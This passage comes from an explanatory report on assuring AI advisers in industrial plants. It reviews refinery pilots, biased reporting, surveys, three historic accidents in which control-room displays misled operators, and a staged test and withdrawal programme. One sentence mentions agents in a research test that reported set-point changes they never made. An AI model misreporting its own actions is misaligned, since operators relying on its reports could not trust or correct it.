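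Four years is a strong record for one column, and the staged introduction probably helped. But the companies do not define a "model-related problem" or say how often operators switched to conventional control. The 40% saving may also be partly due to the choice of a column that operators controlled by hand. ENEOS deliberately did not use the AI on loops that conventional automation already handled well, where it would have had less to improve.

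### The Port Arthur pilot

TotalEnergies and Honeywell began a pilot in October 2024 at the Port Arthur refinery in Texas. The pilot covers a delayed coker, a unit that uses heat to break heavy oil into lighter products. If steam pressure falls too far, a compressor can trip and shut the unit down. The AI adviser warns operators of a coming pressure drop so that they can cut off less important steam users in time.

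The published warning times vary:

| Date | Source | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Frederic Robert, TotalEnergies | 12 minutes on average, for five pressure dips |
| June 2026 | Thomas Klein, TotalEnergies | 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, with an average gain of about 18 |
| August 2026 | Russ Ford, Honeywell | Up to 10 minutes before potential alarms |

Robert's and Klein's figures come from two Control Global articles, *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) and *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026), respectively. The third set is from Ford's *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (2026). Industry EMEA reports 5 to 10 minutes for pilots at TotalEnergies and Chevron together. The figures may cover different events or model versions. Klein's average is hard to reconcile with a range of 10 to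 18 minutes unless almost every gain was near the top of that range.

None of these accounts gives the number of false warnings or missed dips. Even if the adviser had caught all five dips that occurred, its true detection rate could be as low as 55%. By June 2026, operators had acted on at least two of its warnings, but two cases are too few to show how often acting on a warning prevents a shutdown.

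The pilot also included two models that had similar reported accuracy, about 75%, but differed in usefulness. One predicted when the heater tubes would need cleaning, and Klein saw strong potential for using it in scheduling. The other predicted the level in the coke drums, but TotalEnergies dropped it because the decision to switch drums depends on conditions the model does not cover.

A separate tool suggests responses to alarms based on past events. TotalEnergies' experts approved its guidance for more than 300 coker tags (individual measurements or devices), and the tool is still under evaluation. Klein said it was most valuable for newer operators. A trial with planted errors would be a good way to test how much they rely on its advice.

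Ford describes a later Honeywell pilot at Borouge's Ruwais site in which an AI agent found and corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight. Ford does not say how many situations the agent handled or whether it ever acted wrongly.

### Failures and missing reports

None of these accounts describes an accident caused by an AI recommendation. The closest things to failures are Dow's decision against wider use and the discarded drum model. The agents described earlier, which reported imaginary set-point changes in a real air-handling plant, made a clearer error, but they did so during a research test.

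Reports from use give a favourable picture partly because of who publishes them. Klein and Robert spoke at Honeywell's user conferences, Sakura spoke at Yokogawa's, and Ashcraft talked to the magazine at AspenTech's. Suppose 40 plants try an adviser, eight are pleased with it and present their results, and the other 32 stop using it without reporting why. The public would see eight successes and no failures, although only 20% of the trials succeeded.

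Companies have even less reason to publish a near miss, in which an operator corrects bad advice just in time. Nobody was hurt, and a report could worry customers or expose a weakness to attackers. Others at the plant may not notice the event if the operator enters a better set-point and carries on.

Even serious incidents can lack the records needed to explain them. According to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, the security company Dragos found that fewer than 10% of OT networks have network monitoring. In 2025, 30% of its incident investigations began with a hunch that something was wrong, and in most of those cases nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. Dragos sells monitoring, so it has an interest in this finding. An investigator could not tell from network records whether a recommendation was right, and would need the adviser's inputs, its output and the operator's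 response.

### What the surveys measure

Recent surveys cover security and recovery more than AI advice. The largest set of figures on manual operation comes from the SANS Institute, which sells security training. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could maintain safe production by hand, without central control systems, for more than 48 hours. Of these, 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially, and 40% did not know.

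*Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) lists seven sponsors: Acronis, Claroty, Corsha, Dispel, Dragos, Fortinet and OPSWAT. Several sell monitoring tools for industrial networks. Zorz describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Hinton calls them industrial security professionals. If Hinton is right, some of the 40% may not know because they don't run the plant, while operators at the same site could have answered.

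The question also describes a more severe situation than the loss of an AI adviser. If the reactor adviser fails, the cooling-water controller still holds its set-point and the operator chooses the next one, as before. The 15% is therefore not the share of plants that could manage without AI. It is more relevant to an attack that also disables the control system, and to plants where operators have lost practice in running the process themselves.

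In the same survey, only 29% of organisations tested their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% had never formally tested them. Another 2026 SANS survey asked senior security executives how operations would fare if the office IT were fully compromised. SANS does not say how many answered, but all who did expected production to continue, 62% of them temporarily on manual controls. Only 14% reported routine technical testing, and 58% of their emergency exercises required plant managers and frontline operators to take part.

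*New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (SANS Institute, 2025) summarises SANS's previous survey, which had more than 330 respondents. The survey found that organisations detected nearly half of incidents within 24 hours but often took weeks to recover. These were security incidents, so the figures do not show how quickly a plant would notice an adviser's errors.

Survey results also depend heavily on the sample and the question. In the 2026 SANS survey, 34% of respondents reported a cyber incident in their control systems over the past year. In October 2026, Claroty, which sells protection for cyber-physical systems, published *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators*, a survey of 2,000 business and technology leaders. In that survey, 58% reported an attack that affected operations over a similar period.

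Surveys about AI in OT may not concern advice to operators. For example, Nozomi Networks' *State of AI in OT Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) presents an Industrial Cyber survey on the adoption, benefits and risks of AI in OT security. An AI that looks for network intruders is a different product from one that recommends a cooling-water flow. Neither the SANS figures on manual operation nor Claroty's figure on attacks measures how many plants use AI advisers or check their recommendations.

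### Records that would settle more

As in the generator example, savings do not show whether the advice was right. They can come from a smaller safety margin, for instance if the reactor adviser cuts water use 10% by letting the vessel run two degrees hotter.

Owners could answer more of the open questions by publishing these records, with commercial details removed:

| Record | What it would show |
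|---|---|
| Every recommendation and its outcome, including false and missed warnings | How often the adviser is right |
| Every override, with the readings, the reason and the result | Whether operators reject the right recommendations |
| Errors over time, with dates of model updates and sensor repairs | Whether the adviser drifts, and whether updates help |
| Hours when the adviser was switched off or outside its validated range | How much of the plant's operation the results cover |
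| Near misses | What harm bad advice could have done, and who or what prevented it |

An override rate means little without a record of whether each recommendation was right. Suppose two plants each receive 1,000 recommendations, 60 of them wrong, and operators at each plant reject 60. At the first plant, 50 of the rejected recommendations are wrong, so operators catch 83% of the bad advice. At the second, only ten are wrong, so operators catch 17%. Both plants would report a 6% error rate and a 6% override rate.

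## Accidents in which displays misled operators

The published accounts of AI advisers in working plants describe no accidents. This section covers three older accidents, all examined by official investigators, in which a display misled people in a control room. None involved machine learning, but they are relevant to AI advisers because an adviser takes its readings from the same kinds of instrument and reaches the operator through the same kinds of screen. None involved an intruder either, although attackers have also falsified what operators see.

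### A valve light at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The turbine and reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the valve should have closed once the pressure had fallen, but it stuck open. Instruments in the control room indicated that it was closed, so the staff did not know that cooling water was escaping through it as steam.

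A light on the control panel misled the operators. It was on while the electromagnet that opened the valve had power, and it went out when the control system cut that power. The light therefore showed the command to the valve, but operators thought it showed the valve's position.

Other instruments made the mistake harder to notice. None showed how much water covered the reactor core, so the operators relied on the water level in the pressuriser, the tank with the stuck valve at its top. That level was high because water was surging up towards the open valve, but the operators concluded that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency pumps that were adding more. Nobody closed a second valve in the same line until 6:22. About half of the core melted.

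The display showed a command as if it were the equipment's actual state. The reactor adviser could do the same in supervisory mode, where it writes set-points itself. Suppose it sends the controller a set-point of 46 cubic metres an hour and the screen shows "Cooling-water flow: 46", but the valve has stuck and the true flow is still 38.

To test for this, an engineer can jam the valve at 38 in a simulator just after the adviser sends 46. The display passes if it shows the measured flow beside the requested one and marks the difference within, say, a minute. The engineer should also check the adviser's next recommendation, which will be based on the wrong flow if the model uses the requested value instead of the measured one. Finally, the engineer should ask the operators what the flow is. If they answer 46, the screen has misled them, even if 38 appears somewhere on it.

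### An overfilled tower at Texas City

A measured value can also mislead operators. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), describes how operators overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it after maintenance.

The tower was 52 metres tall, but its level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span that ended 2.7 metres above the bottom. Once the liquid rose past that height, the reading could not show how much the tower held. The written procedure called for a reading of 50%, but operators usually filled the tower further because running out of liquid at the bottom could damage a furnace.

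During the night, the crew filled the tower until the transmitter showed 99%. The true level was about 4 metres. An alarm set at 72% had gone off at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on for the rest of the startup. A separate backup alarm, set at about 78%, never sounded, and nobody noticed. The day shift resumed pumping at 9:51. The control board operator understood that the liquid was not to go to storage and kept the outlet valve closed.

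| Time | Level on the display | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% (2.6 m) | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% (2.6 m) | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% (2.4 m) | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% (2.4 m) | 48 m |

The reading fell while the tower filled because the transmitter worked by buoyancy. Once liquid covered the transmitter completely, its output depended on the density of the liquid, which drops as the liquid warms. The operator expected the level to fall as the tower heated up, so the reading looked right. The backup alarm didn't sound, which seemed to confirm the reading. Nobody could check the level by eye, because the tower's sight glass had been too dirty to use for years.

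The flow readings could have exposed the problem, but inflow and outflow were on separate screens and the system did not calculate the difference. At 10:10, liquid was entering at 20,000 barrels a day. The display showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving, although the CSB concludes that there was probably no outflow. Even the displayed flows implied that liquid was accumulating at 15,900 barrels a day, or about 105 cubic metres an hour. Investigators had found a similar display fault behind explosions at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994. The British safety regulator recommended then that control systems include an overview of the process and, where appropriate, a summary of what enters and leaves.

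At 12:41 the pressure in the tower rose. The crew blamed overheating, which had caused high pressure in earlier startups, and vented the tower. They began opening the outlet a minute later, but liquid did not start to flow out until 12:59. The contents were still expanding as they warmed, and at 13:14 liquid spilled over the top. Relief valves sent almost 200,000 litres towards a drum whose stack was open to the air. The drum overflowed, and the vapour exploded at about 13:20. The drum's high-level alarm registered only when the explosion happened.

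The instrument was operating outside its range but still showed an ordinary-looking value. An AI adviser would receive 78% as a valid input, and its confidence might well be high, since its training records would contain many readings near 78%. The usual checks on single sensors would not help much either, because the reading kept changing and was not stuck at its maximum.

A heat balance could check the reactor's readings, just as the flow balance could have checked the tower's. Warming a cubic metre of water by one degree takes about 1.16 kilowatt-hours. If 40 cubic metres of water an hour enters the jacket at 20 °C and appears to leave at 30 °C, it should be removing about 40 × 10 × 1.16 = 464 kilowatts. If the reaction is releasing 600 kilowatts at the current feed rate and little heat leaves by other routes, either the vessel is heating up or one of the readings is wrong. The adviser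 should warn the operator in both cases.

In a simulator, the tester can push the true outlet temperature past the thermometer's upper limit while the reading drifts slowly back into the normal range. The tester should record how far the true temperature has risen before the adviser marks the reading as doubtful. The test should include startups, because Amoco, which owned the refinery before BP, found from 15 years of data that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than in normal operation. Recorded plant data may contain no startups, as the earlier tests of models showed.

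### Silent alarms before the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people lost power, and parts of the US had none for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes two computer failures that afternoon, one at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, and one at MISO, the organisation that coordinated reliability in FirstEnergy's region.

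FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while it was processing an alarm. The control system kept collecting valid data from the grid, but nothing drew the operators' attention to changes. The system also had no way to warn them that the alarms had failed.

| Time | What happened | Response at FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives | Operators do not know that alarms have stopped |
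| 14:27 | A major line disconnects and reconnects | A neighbouring utility phones at 14:32, and an operator dismisses the report |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails, 13 minutes after the main one | IT staff receive automatic pages but do not tell the operators |
| 15:05 | A second major line touches a tree and fails | Operators receive no alarm |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server | They do not ask the operators whether the alarms work |
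| 15:32 | A third major line touches a tree and fails | Operators receive no alarm |
| 15:41 | The line from 14:27 fails for good | An operator realises at 15:42 that the alarms are dead |

Checks during the restart showed every expected process running, so the IT staff thought they had solved the problem, but the alarm software was still frozen. Meanwhile, several paper charts in the control room showed flat lines because the pens kept drawing the last valid value. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed the flat lines.

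MISO might have warned FirstEnergy, but its model of the grid was effectively out of use from 12:15 to 16:04. The model, a state estimator, combines measurements into a consistent picture of the grid, which other software uses to work out what would happen if another line failed. At 12:15 its results contained a large error because it treated a disconnected line as in service. An analyst switched off the automatic run, which normally took place every five minutes, and corrected the problem by hand, but then forgot to switch the automatic run back on before going to lunch.

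Colleagues noticed the problem at about 14:40. The model then failed again because it still included another line that had gone out of service at 14:02. An engineer suspected this, but MISO's operators replied that their data showed the line in service. About twenty minutes later they phoned the neighbouring coordinator and learned that the engineer was right. The model was fully back in use two minutes before failures began to spread across the grid.

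FirstEnergy's operators had taken silence for normality. A silent maintenance adviser invites the same mistake, and operators cannot easily tell by waiting whether it has stalled or every pump is healthy. If alarms arrive at random, at an average rate of r a day, the chance of a gap of t days without any is:

P(no alarms) = e^(−rt)

If the adviser raises two alarms a day on average, a whole day passes without one 14% of the time. The chance of seeing no alarms falls to 5% over a day and a half. If the adviser averages one alarm a week, the chance takes three weeks to fall to 5%.

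A tester can freeze the alarm process while leaving the server on, then time how long the screen takes to report a fault. The test should include the switch to the backup server, because FirstEnergy's alarm software was still stalled when it moved to the backup and brought that server down too. In daily use, separate software could send the AI adviser a planted case every hour, such as vibration data from a pump known to be failing, and warn the operators if no flag comes back. After a restart, the flag for a planted case should reach the operator's screen before anyone declares the system repaired, because checking only that the program was running would not have revealed that FirstEnergy's alarms were not working at 15:08.

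MISO's failure suggests also testing what the screen shows when someone switches off the adviser's scheduled run. It should show the age of the last recommendation and withdraw that recommendation once it is older than a limit that process engineers have set.

### Hindsight and the other causes

Hindsight makes it easy to pick out the reading that mattered, which can make a display look more decisive than it was. The actual levels in the Texas City table were calculated after the explosion. A reader who sees 78% beside 48 metres notices the contradiction at once, but the operator had only the 78% reading, among many others from three process units.

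The operator had other difficulties. By BP's own assessment, running the three units in normal conditions took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, and the startup added to that. The operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, sleeping five to six hours a night. The only supervisor on the shift with experience of the unit left at 10:47 for a family emergency, and nobody took over. BP had cut its central training department from 28 people to eight. Operators had reported the faulty transmitter before the startup, but supervisors postponed the repair. One supervisor stopped the alarm checks for lack of time, then initialled them as complete.

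Better displays alone would not have fixed all the problems behind these accidents. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* reports that the board made 26 recommendations to nine organisations and has successfully closed 25 of them. A study of Three Mile Island for the NRC examined operator training and emergency procedures as well as control room design.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the body that set reliability rules for the North American grid, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and holds people and organisations responsible for their decisions and omissions. The warning against blaming a machine is fair, but the display still mattered. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before, and continuing to use it without any warning of a failure was itself a decision. Working alarms would not have kept the lines off the trees,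 but they would have given the operators about an hour, from the line failure at 15:05 until the cascade began, to reduce the load on the grid.

Some of the evidence is less affected by hindsight. FirstEnergy's phone recordings show how operators responded to reports of trouble before anyone knew there would be a blackout. At Texas City, the CSB examined computer records of 19 startups over five years and found that the level had risen above the transmitter's range in 15, including the last, which ended in the explosion. In the other 14, operators lost track of the true level without causing an explosion. The display fault was frequent at this tower, but it was not enough by itself to cause a disaster.

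A simulator trial can avoid hindsight, as the experiments on overreliance do, by giving crews several ordinary startups and one in which the tower overfills, without telling them which is which. Half the crews would see inflow and outflow on one screen, and half on separate screens. The difference in how soon they notice the overfilling would show how much the display matters.

### How common such displays are

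One well-documented accident is enough to prove that a display can mislead operators in a particular way. The 2003 Northeast blackout, for example, showed that operators can fail to notice when their alarms stop. But investigators choose their cases because something went badly wrong, so their reports cannot show how often displays mislead operators, or how often operators notice in time.

Accident reports alone can't show whether misleading displays raise the risk of accidents, because such displays may be just as common in control rooms without accidents. If nine out of ten accident reports mentioned a misleading display, and nine out of ten control rooms without accidents also had one, there would be no sign that the displays raised the risk. The 19 startups at Texas City provide a rare count that includes uneventful days, but they all involved one tower and one transmitter, and they can't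 show how often AI advisers would mislead operators.

The blackout is reason enough for an owner to freeze an alarm process in a simulator, a test that might take an afternoon. Rebuilding every screen in a control room costs much more, and to judge whether it is worthwhile, the owner would need to know how often the present screens mislead the plant's own operators.

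## A test programme for one adviser, step by step

The tests suggested so far are in no particular order. Cheap tests should come first, because they can rule out a poor adviser before anyone pays for expensive ones, and tests on the running plant should come last. The programme below takes the reactor adviser from a written specification to daily use. All limits, pass marks and costs are illustrative, and each plant's process engineers would have to set their own.

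### Four entries before the first test

The owner first writes down what the adviser may do, where it may do it, how badly it could go wrong and what replaces it.

| Entry | Reactor adviser |
|---|---|
| Permitted task | Recommend a cooling-water flow between 38 and 50 cubic metres an hour, which the operator types in |
| Validated range | Feed flow of 8 to 12 cubic metres an hour, cooling water arriving at 8 to 22 °C, the present feedstock, steady operation only |
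| Worst credible bad advice | 38 when the reactor needs 50, with no warning on the screen. The vessel passes 90 °C, a €50,000 batch spoils, and the safety system may have to stop the feed at 110 °C |
| Fallback | The controller holds its last set-point, and the operator picks the next one from a table of approved flows |

A few lines of conventional code can block any recommendation outside 38 to 50 cubic metres an hour, so the worst advice that can get through is 12 cubic metres an hour too low. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) supports this approach. It says that back-up from components that do not learn may reduce how much a safety argument has to prove about the model.

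Engineers then need to turn the safety requirement into something they can measure. In a driving example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car has to identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. For the model, this becomes a requirement that the box it draws around each pedestrian be at most 10% larger than necessary. For the reactor, "advice must not take the vessel above 90 °C" might become "no recommendation may be more than six cubic metres an hour too low without a warning". In the rest of the programme, engineers count any recommendation that breaks this limit as a dangerous error.

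Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), written for ships and offshore installations, would add foreseeable misuse to the specification. For example, an operator might follow the adviser during start-up because a number is on the screen. The guidelines also call for a plan in case the fallback fails. If the table of approved flows does not cover the situation, the operator could stop the feed.

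### Five stages

| Stage | What it can reveal | Condition for moving on | In the joint guidance of December 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of historian data | Accuracy across seasons, drift, responses to past sensor faults | 85% of advice within three cubic metres an hour, and at most four dangerous errors in a year | Not by name |
| Simulator | What happens when someone follows the advice, including in rare conditions | Advice never takes the simulated vessel above 90 °C | Yes |
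| Real controllers, simulated plant | Wrong units, delays, lost connections, misleading displays, operators' reactions | Every test in the next table passed | Yes |
| Shadow running | Quality of live data, false warnings, changes since the records | 300 laboratory results with no dangerous error, and at most one false warning a week | Not by name |
| Supervised use | Reliance on the advice, workload, effects on the plant | Three months without a suspension, and a review of every override | Only as further testing in production |

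The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC starts with quick, low-fidelity tests on separate equipment. It then moves to realistic systems outside production, including real hardware, and allows further testing in production only after that. Replaying old records would fit the first step.

For the replay, the supplier fits a model to the first year of records and sets the alarm limits on the last month of that year. The tester skips a week and runs the model through the second year, which includes another summer and winter and more scale in the jacket. The adviser must receive only the values that were available at the time. If an engineer filled a gap in the records a day later, replaying the filled-in record would give the adviser readings it could not have had. The version that goes into the plant will probably be fitted to both years, so shadow running will be its first test on unfamiliar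 data.

The simulated vessel responds to the advice. The tester runs all 216 combinations of nine feed flows, eight water temperatures and three amounts of scale, then adds more combinations around any unexpected result. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model of vehicle stopping distances that behaved safely across a regular grid of conditions except at three points. Testers might need more data around those points to find where the model becomes unsafe.

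The simulator also needs checking. *Assurance of simulation models* (2021), from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, bases the amount of checking on the risk of using the simulator. It covers simulators built from physical principles and leaves data-driven ones to a separate document. A reactor simulator fitted to the same records as the adviser could share the adviser's mistakes, so one based on heat-balance equations makes a better test.

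In the next stage, engineers connect a real controller, the operator display and a copy of the historian to a computer that calculates the plant's readings. This arrangement, called hardware in the loop, exposes faults that a pure simulation can miss, such as a clock set to the wrong time zone. Operators can also take part without putting the reactor at risk.

During shadow running, nobody on shift should see the advice, because an operator who sees that the adviser recommends 46 may choose 46. If shadow running lasts from November to February and the water never gets warmer than 14 °C, the owner should limit the validated range to 14 °C until the adviser has run through warmer weather.

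Supervised use is the first stage in which operators see live advice. The adviser stays in advisory mode, and a process engineer is present on each shift that uses it. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a six-month hospital trial in which an eye-disease system guides clinicians who can overrule it. ENEOS also spent six months at this stage.

AMLAS also calls for a log of the errors engineers expect, with a planned response to each. If the adviser gives poor advice in the replay whenever the feed flow jumps, the planned response might be to hide the advice for ten minutes. The tester can then check this response in the simulator.

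### Ten tests with pass marks

The tester runs the first nine tests on the real controllers with the simulated plant. Each test takes 30 runs at different loads, and the adviser must meet the pass mark in every run. The last test involves 20 trained operators.

| Test | Injected condition | Expected response | Pass mark (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen sensor | Feed temperature repeats its last value | Screen names the reading and withdraws the advice | Within 10 minutes |
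| Missing reading | Each of the eight readings disappears in turn | Screen names the reading and withdraws the advice | Within 1 minute |
| Stale data | All readings arrive 15 minutes late | Screen shows the age of the data and withdraws the advice | Within 1 minute |
| Wrong units | Feed flow arrives in tonnes instead of cubic metres | Warning that the readings disagree | Within 2 hours |
| New feedstock | Feed gives off 15% more heat, which no sensor measures directly | Warning that the vessel is warmer than predicted | Within 1 hour, vessel below 90 °C |
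| Start-up | Vessel warms from 20 to 80 °C | "No recommendation: start-up" | No advice until an hour of steady operation |
| Warm water | Cooling water arrives at 27 °C | Range warning and an approved default flow | Within 5 minutes |
| Unannounced model update | Another model version replaces the approved one | Software blocks it and alerts the owner | No advice from the new version |
| Lost connection | Tester unplugs the adviser from the historian, then from the display | Old advice disappears, and the controller holds its set-point | Within 1 minute |
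| Planted wrong advice | Screen shows 40 when the reactor needs 48, and other readings reveal the mistake | Operator rejects the advice and uses the fallback | At most 2 of 20 operators accept it |

Wrong units can be hard to notice. A water temperature of 15 °C sent in Fahrenheit arrives as 59, which any range check would catch. But if a cubic metre of feed weighs 0.9 tonnes, a feed flow of 10 in cubic metres arrives as 9 when sent in tonnes, which looks like ordinary operation. Only a comparison with other readings, such as a heat balance, can expose this error.

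The software can block an unannounced update by comparing the model file's digital fingerprint with the approved one. This does not work if the model runs on the supplier's servers, where the supplier can replace it without changing anything at the plant. The owner could instead send the model a fixed set of reference cases every morning and compare its answers with those on file.

The programme must also specify which figure a pass mark applies to. In one Bureau Veritas example, accuracy on data outside the training range must be at least 80%. The model averages 82% but falls to 76% at its worst, so it passes only if the mark applies to the average. For the reactor, the worst condition matters more, because good results in spring do not make up for inadequate cooling in August.

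### What a run without failures proves

According to a US Department of Defense guidebook (2025), comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs are unpredictable and can change when the input changes slightly. The owner cannot test every situation, and so has to work out how much a limited number of trials proves.

If the adviser fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

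(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small

The last column below assumes that each laboratory result, of which the reactor gets three a day, is one independent trial.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10 days |
| 300 | 1% | 100 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 27 years |

The limit rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and about 9.2/n with four. The replay allows four dangerous errors in roughly 1,100 results, which would support a rate below 0.8%.

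More testing does not make an adviser more accurate. If the reactor adviser's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two cubic metres an hour, about one recommendation in 740 will be more than six cubic metres an hour too low. The adviser could not meet a target of one in 10,000 without a safety margin or a separate check on its output.

The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Thirty clean runs in each of nine conditions make 270 runs, which supports an upper limit of about 1.1% on the failure rate if the nine conditions are equally common. Start-up alone has only 30 runs, so the adviser could still fail in up to 10% of start-ups.

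The tester must record every attempt to pass the test. An adviser that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If a supplier submits ten versions with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

### Why minutes are not separate trials

The historian stores 30,000 minutes of data in three weeks, but these provide far fewer than 30,000 independent tests, too few to support a failure rate of one in 10,000. The reactor at 14:01 is almost the same as at 14:00, with the same feed, water and scale. If the adviser is right at 14:00, it will almost certainly be right a minute later, so the second result adds very little evidence.

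A rough formula shows how much the evidence shrinks. If each error has a correlation of r with the next, and the correlation fades steadily over longer gaps, then n results are worth about this many independent ones when estimating an average:

n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

With r = 0.99, 30,000 minutes are equivalent to about 150 independent results, which support a failure rate of at most 2% by the 3/n rule. Laboratory results from the same tank of feed are also correlated. If their r is 0.5, the 300 results from shadow running are equivalent to only 100 independent ones, and they support a limit of 3% instead of 1%.

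Even this correction overstates the evidence for rare conditions. A week-long heatwave lasts 10,080 minutes but is only one example of a heatwave. A tester can avoid the problem by counting episodes, such as start-ups, warm spells and changes of feedstock.

Operators who reject wrong advice can make up for some of the uncertainty about the model. If none of 20 operators accepts the planted wrong advice, the true acceptance rate is probably below 14%. With a dangerous-error rate of 1%, operators would then follow dangerous advice in at most 0.01 × 0.14 = 0.14% of cases, or about one in 700. If two of the 20 accept the wrong advice, which the pass mark allows, the true acceptance rate could be as high as 28%. These estimates apply to real errors only if the planted ones are as hard to notice.

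### Duties of the four parties

| Party | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Fits the model, tests it and reports its known limits | Announces updates and reports any sign of bad advice |
| Integrator | Connects the readings, checks units and clocks, builds the fallback | Repeats the connection tests after changes |
| Plant owner | Writes the four entries, sets the pass marks, accepts the remaining risk | Logs advice and outcomes, trains operators, decides on withdrawal |
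| Independent tester | Keeps the test cases secret, runs the tests, records every attempt | Retests after changes and repeats the operator trial every year |

Bureau Veritas uses only two roles, a provider that develops the system and a deployer that operates it. The provider evaluates the model and sends its report to the deployer, which then validates the system with real operating data. Adding an integrator makes someone responsible for the connections, where unit and timing errors arise.

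The adviser can fail even if each party does its own job properly. Suppose the supplier tested the model with readings up to two minutes old, but the integrator's connection passes its tests with delays of up to five minutes. In *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, a presentation of DNV's method, Hafver (2025) proposes "assurance contracts" to keep the parties' work consistent. For the reactor, such a contract would state the two-minute limit.

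AMLAS requires testers to keep verification data away from the developers, who might otherwise correct the model's errors on those cases without improving it generally. The reactor's tester therefore needs a reserve of unused cases, since the supplier can tune the next version to any failed cases it has seen. The tester should be more independent when a bad recommendation could do more harm. A separate team within the owner's company may be enough for a pump schedule, but an adviser that could overheat a reactor justifies an outside organisation.

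The owner also has to keep the fallback usable. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses. The reactor's operators could practise with a handheld thermometer and run one shift a month without the adviser.

### Changes that require retesting

The owner should first stop the model from learning during operation. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK nuclear regulator, explains that assuring a continuously learning system requires showing that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which is likely to be infeasible in most cases. DNV notes that a certificate normally valid for three to five years could become invalid with each new data point. Fixing the model avoids constant changes to the software, but the plant around it still changes.

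| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or refitted model | Replay, simulator, first nine tests, 30 days of shadow running |
| New feedstock or product | Simulator, shadow running |
| Cleaned jacket, new valve or pump | Reference cases, shadow running |
| Replaced or recalibrated sensor | Frozen, missing and wrong-unit tests for that reading |
| New controller software or network equipment | First nine tests |
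| New display | Planted wrong advice |
| Move from advisory to supervisory mode | All five stages, plus tests of the limits on what the adviser can change |

The approved version can keep advising while its replacement runs in shadow mode. If the plant has changed, operators should use the fallback until the adviser passes its tests again.

These rules are lighter than some published ones. AMLAS repeats its whole deployment stage for every update, and Bureau Veritas wants each update to go through every stage of the life cycle, with a new approval if the conditions of use change. The lighter rules save time on small jobs such as recalibrating a sensor, but the owner then relies on someone correctly judging that the job is small.

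### Measurements that withdraw the adviser

Some problems call for a pause of a few minutes, which the software can handle. It hides the advice while a reading is missing and shows it again once the reading returns. Other problems call for a suspension that only a process engineer can lift.

| Measurement (illustrative limits) | Action |
|---|---|
| Vessel above 90 °C after an operator followed the advice | Suspend at once |
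| Safety system stops the feed while the adviser is in use | Suspend at once |
| Advice wrong by more than six cubic metres an hour on two days in one week | Suspend |
| Answers to the reference cases change without an approved update | Suspend |
| Cumulative-sum alarm for a small, lasting error | Investigate within a day, and suspend if the cause is still unknown after two |
| More than 2 of 20 operators accept planted wrong advice in the yearly trial | Suspend until a new display or new training passes the trial |

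The owner should check how often each rule would suspend a healthy adviser. The earlier example, a limit of three cubic metres an hour exceeded on two days in one week, is far too strict. If a healthy adviser's errors have a standard deviation of two, 13% of them exceed three. At three results a day, 35% of days have at least one such error, and 77% of weeks have at least two such days. Operators would soon ignore the rule. With a limit of six, a false suspension would occur about once in 14 years, if the errors are independent. The cumulative-sum test covers the smaller errors that this limit misses.

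Bureau Veritas asks the deployer to define, for every automatic safeguard, how the system detects the problem, what it does and whom it notifies. Operators should also be able to stop the system at any time. On a night shift at the reactor, the shift supervisor can therefore switch the adviser off without calling anyone. The engineer who switches it back on must record the reason.

### How AMLAS and DNV's method compare

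AMLAS begins earlier than this programme and covers more of the supplier's work. Its six stages are scope, safety requirements, data, model training, verification and deployment. Together they produce a safety case, a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and assumptions. For the reactor, the claim might be that following the adviser does not push the vessel above 90 °C. The replay and simulator results would be the evidence. The claim would also rest on the assumption that operators respond to warnings, which the planted-advice test can check.

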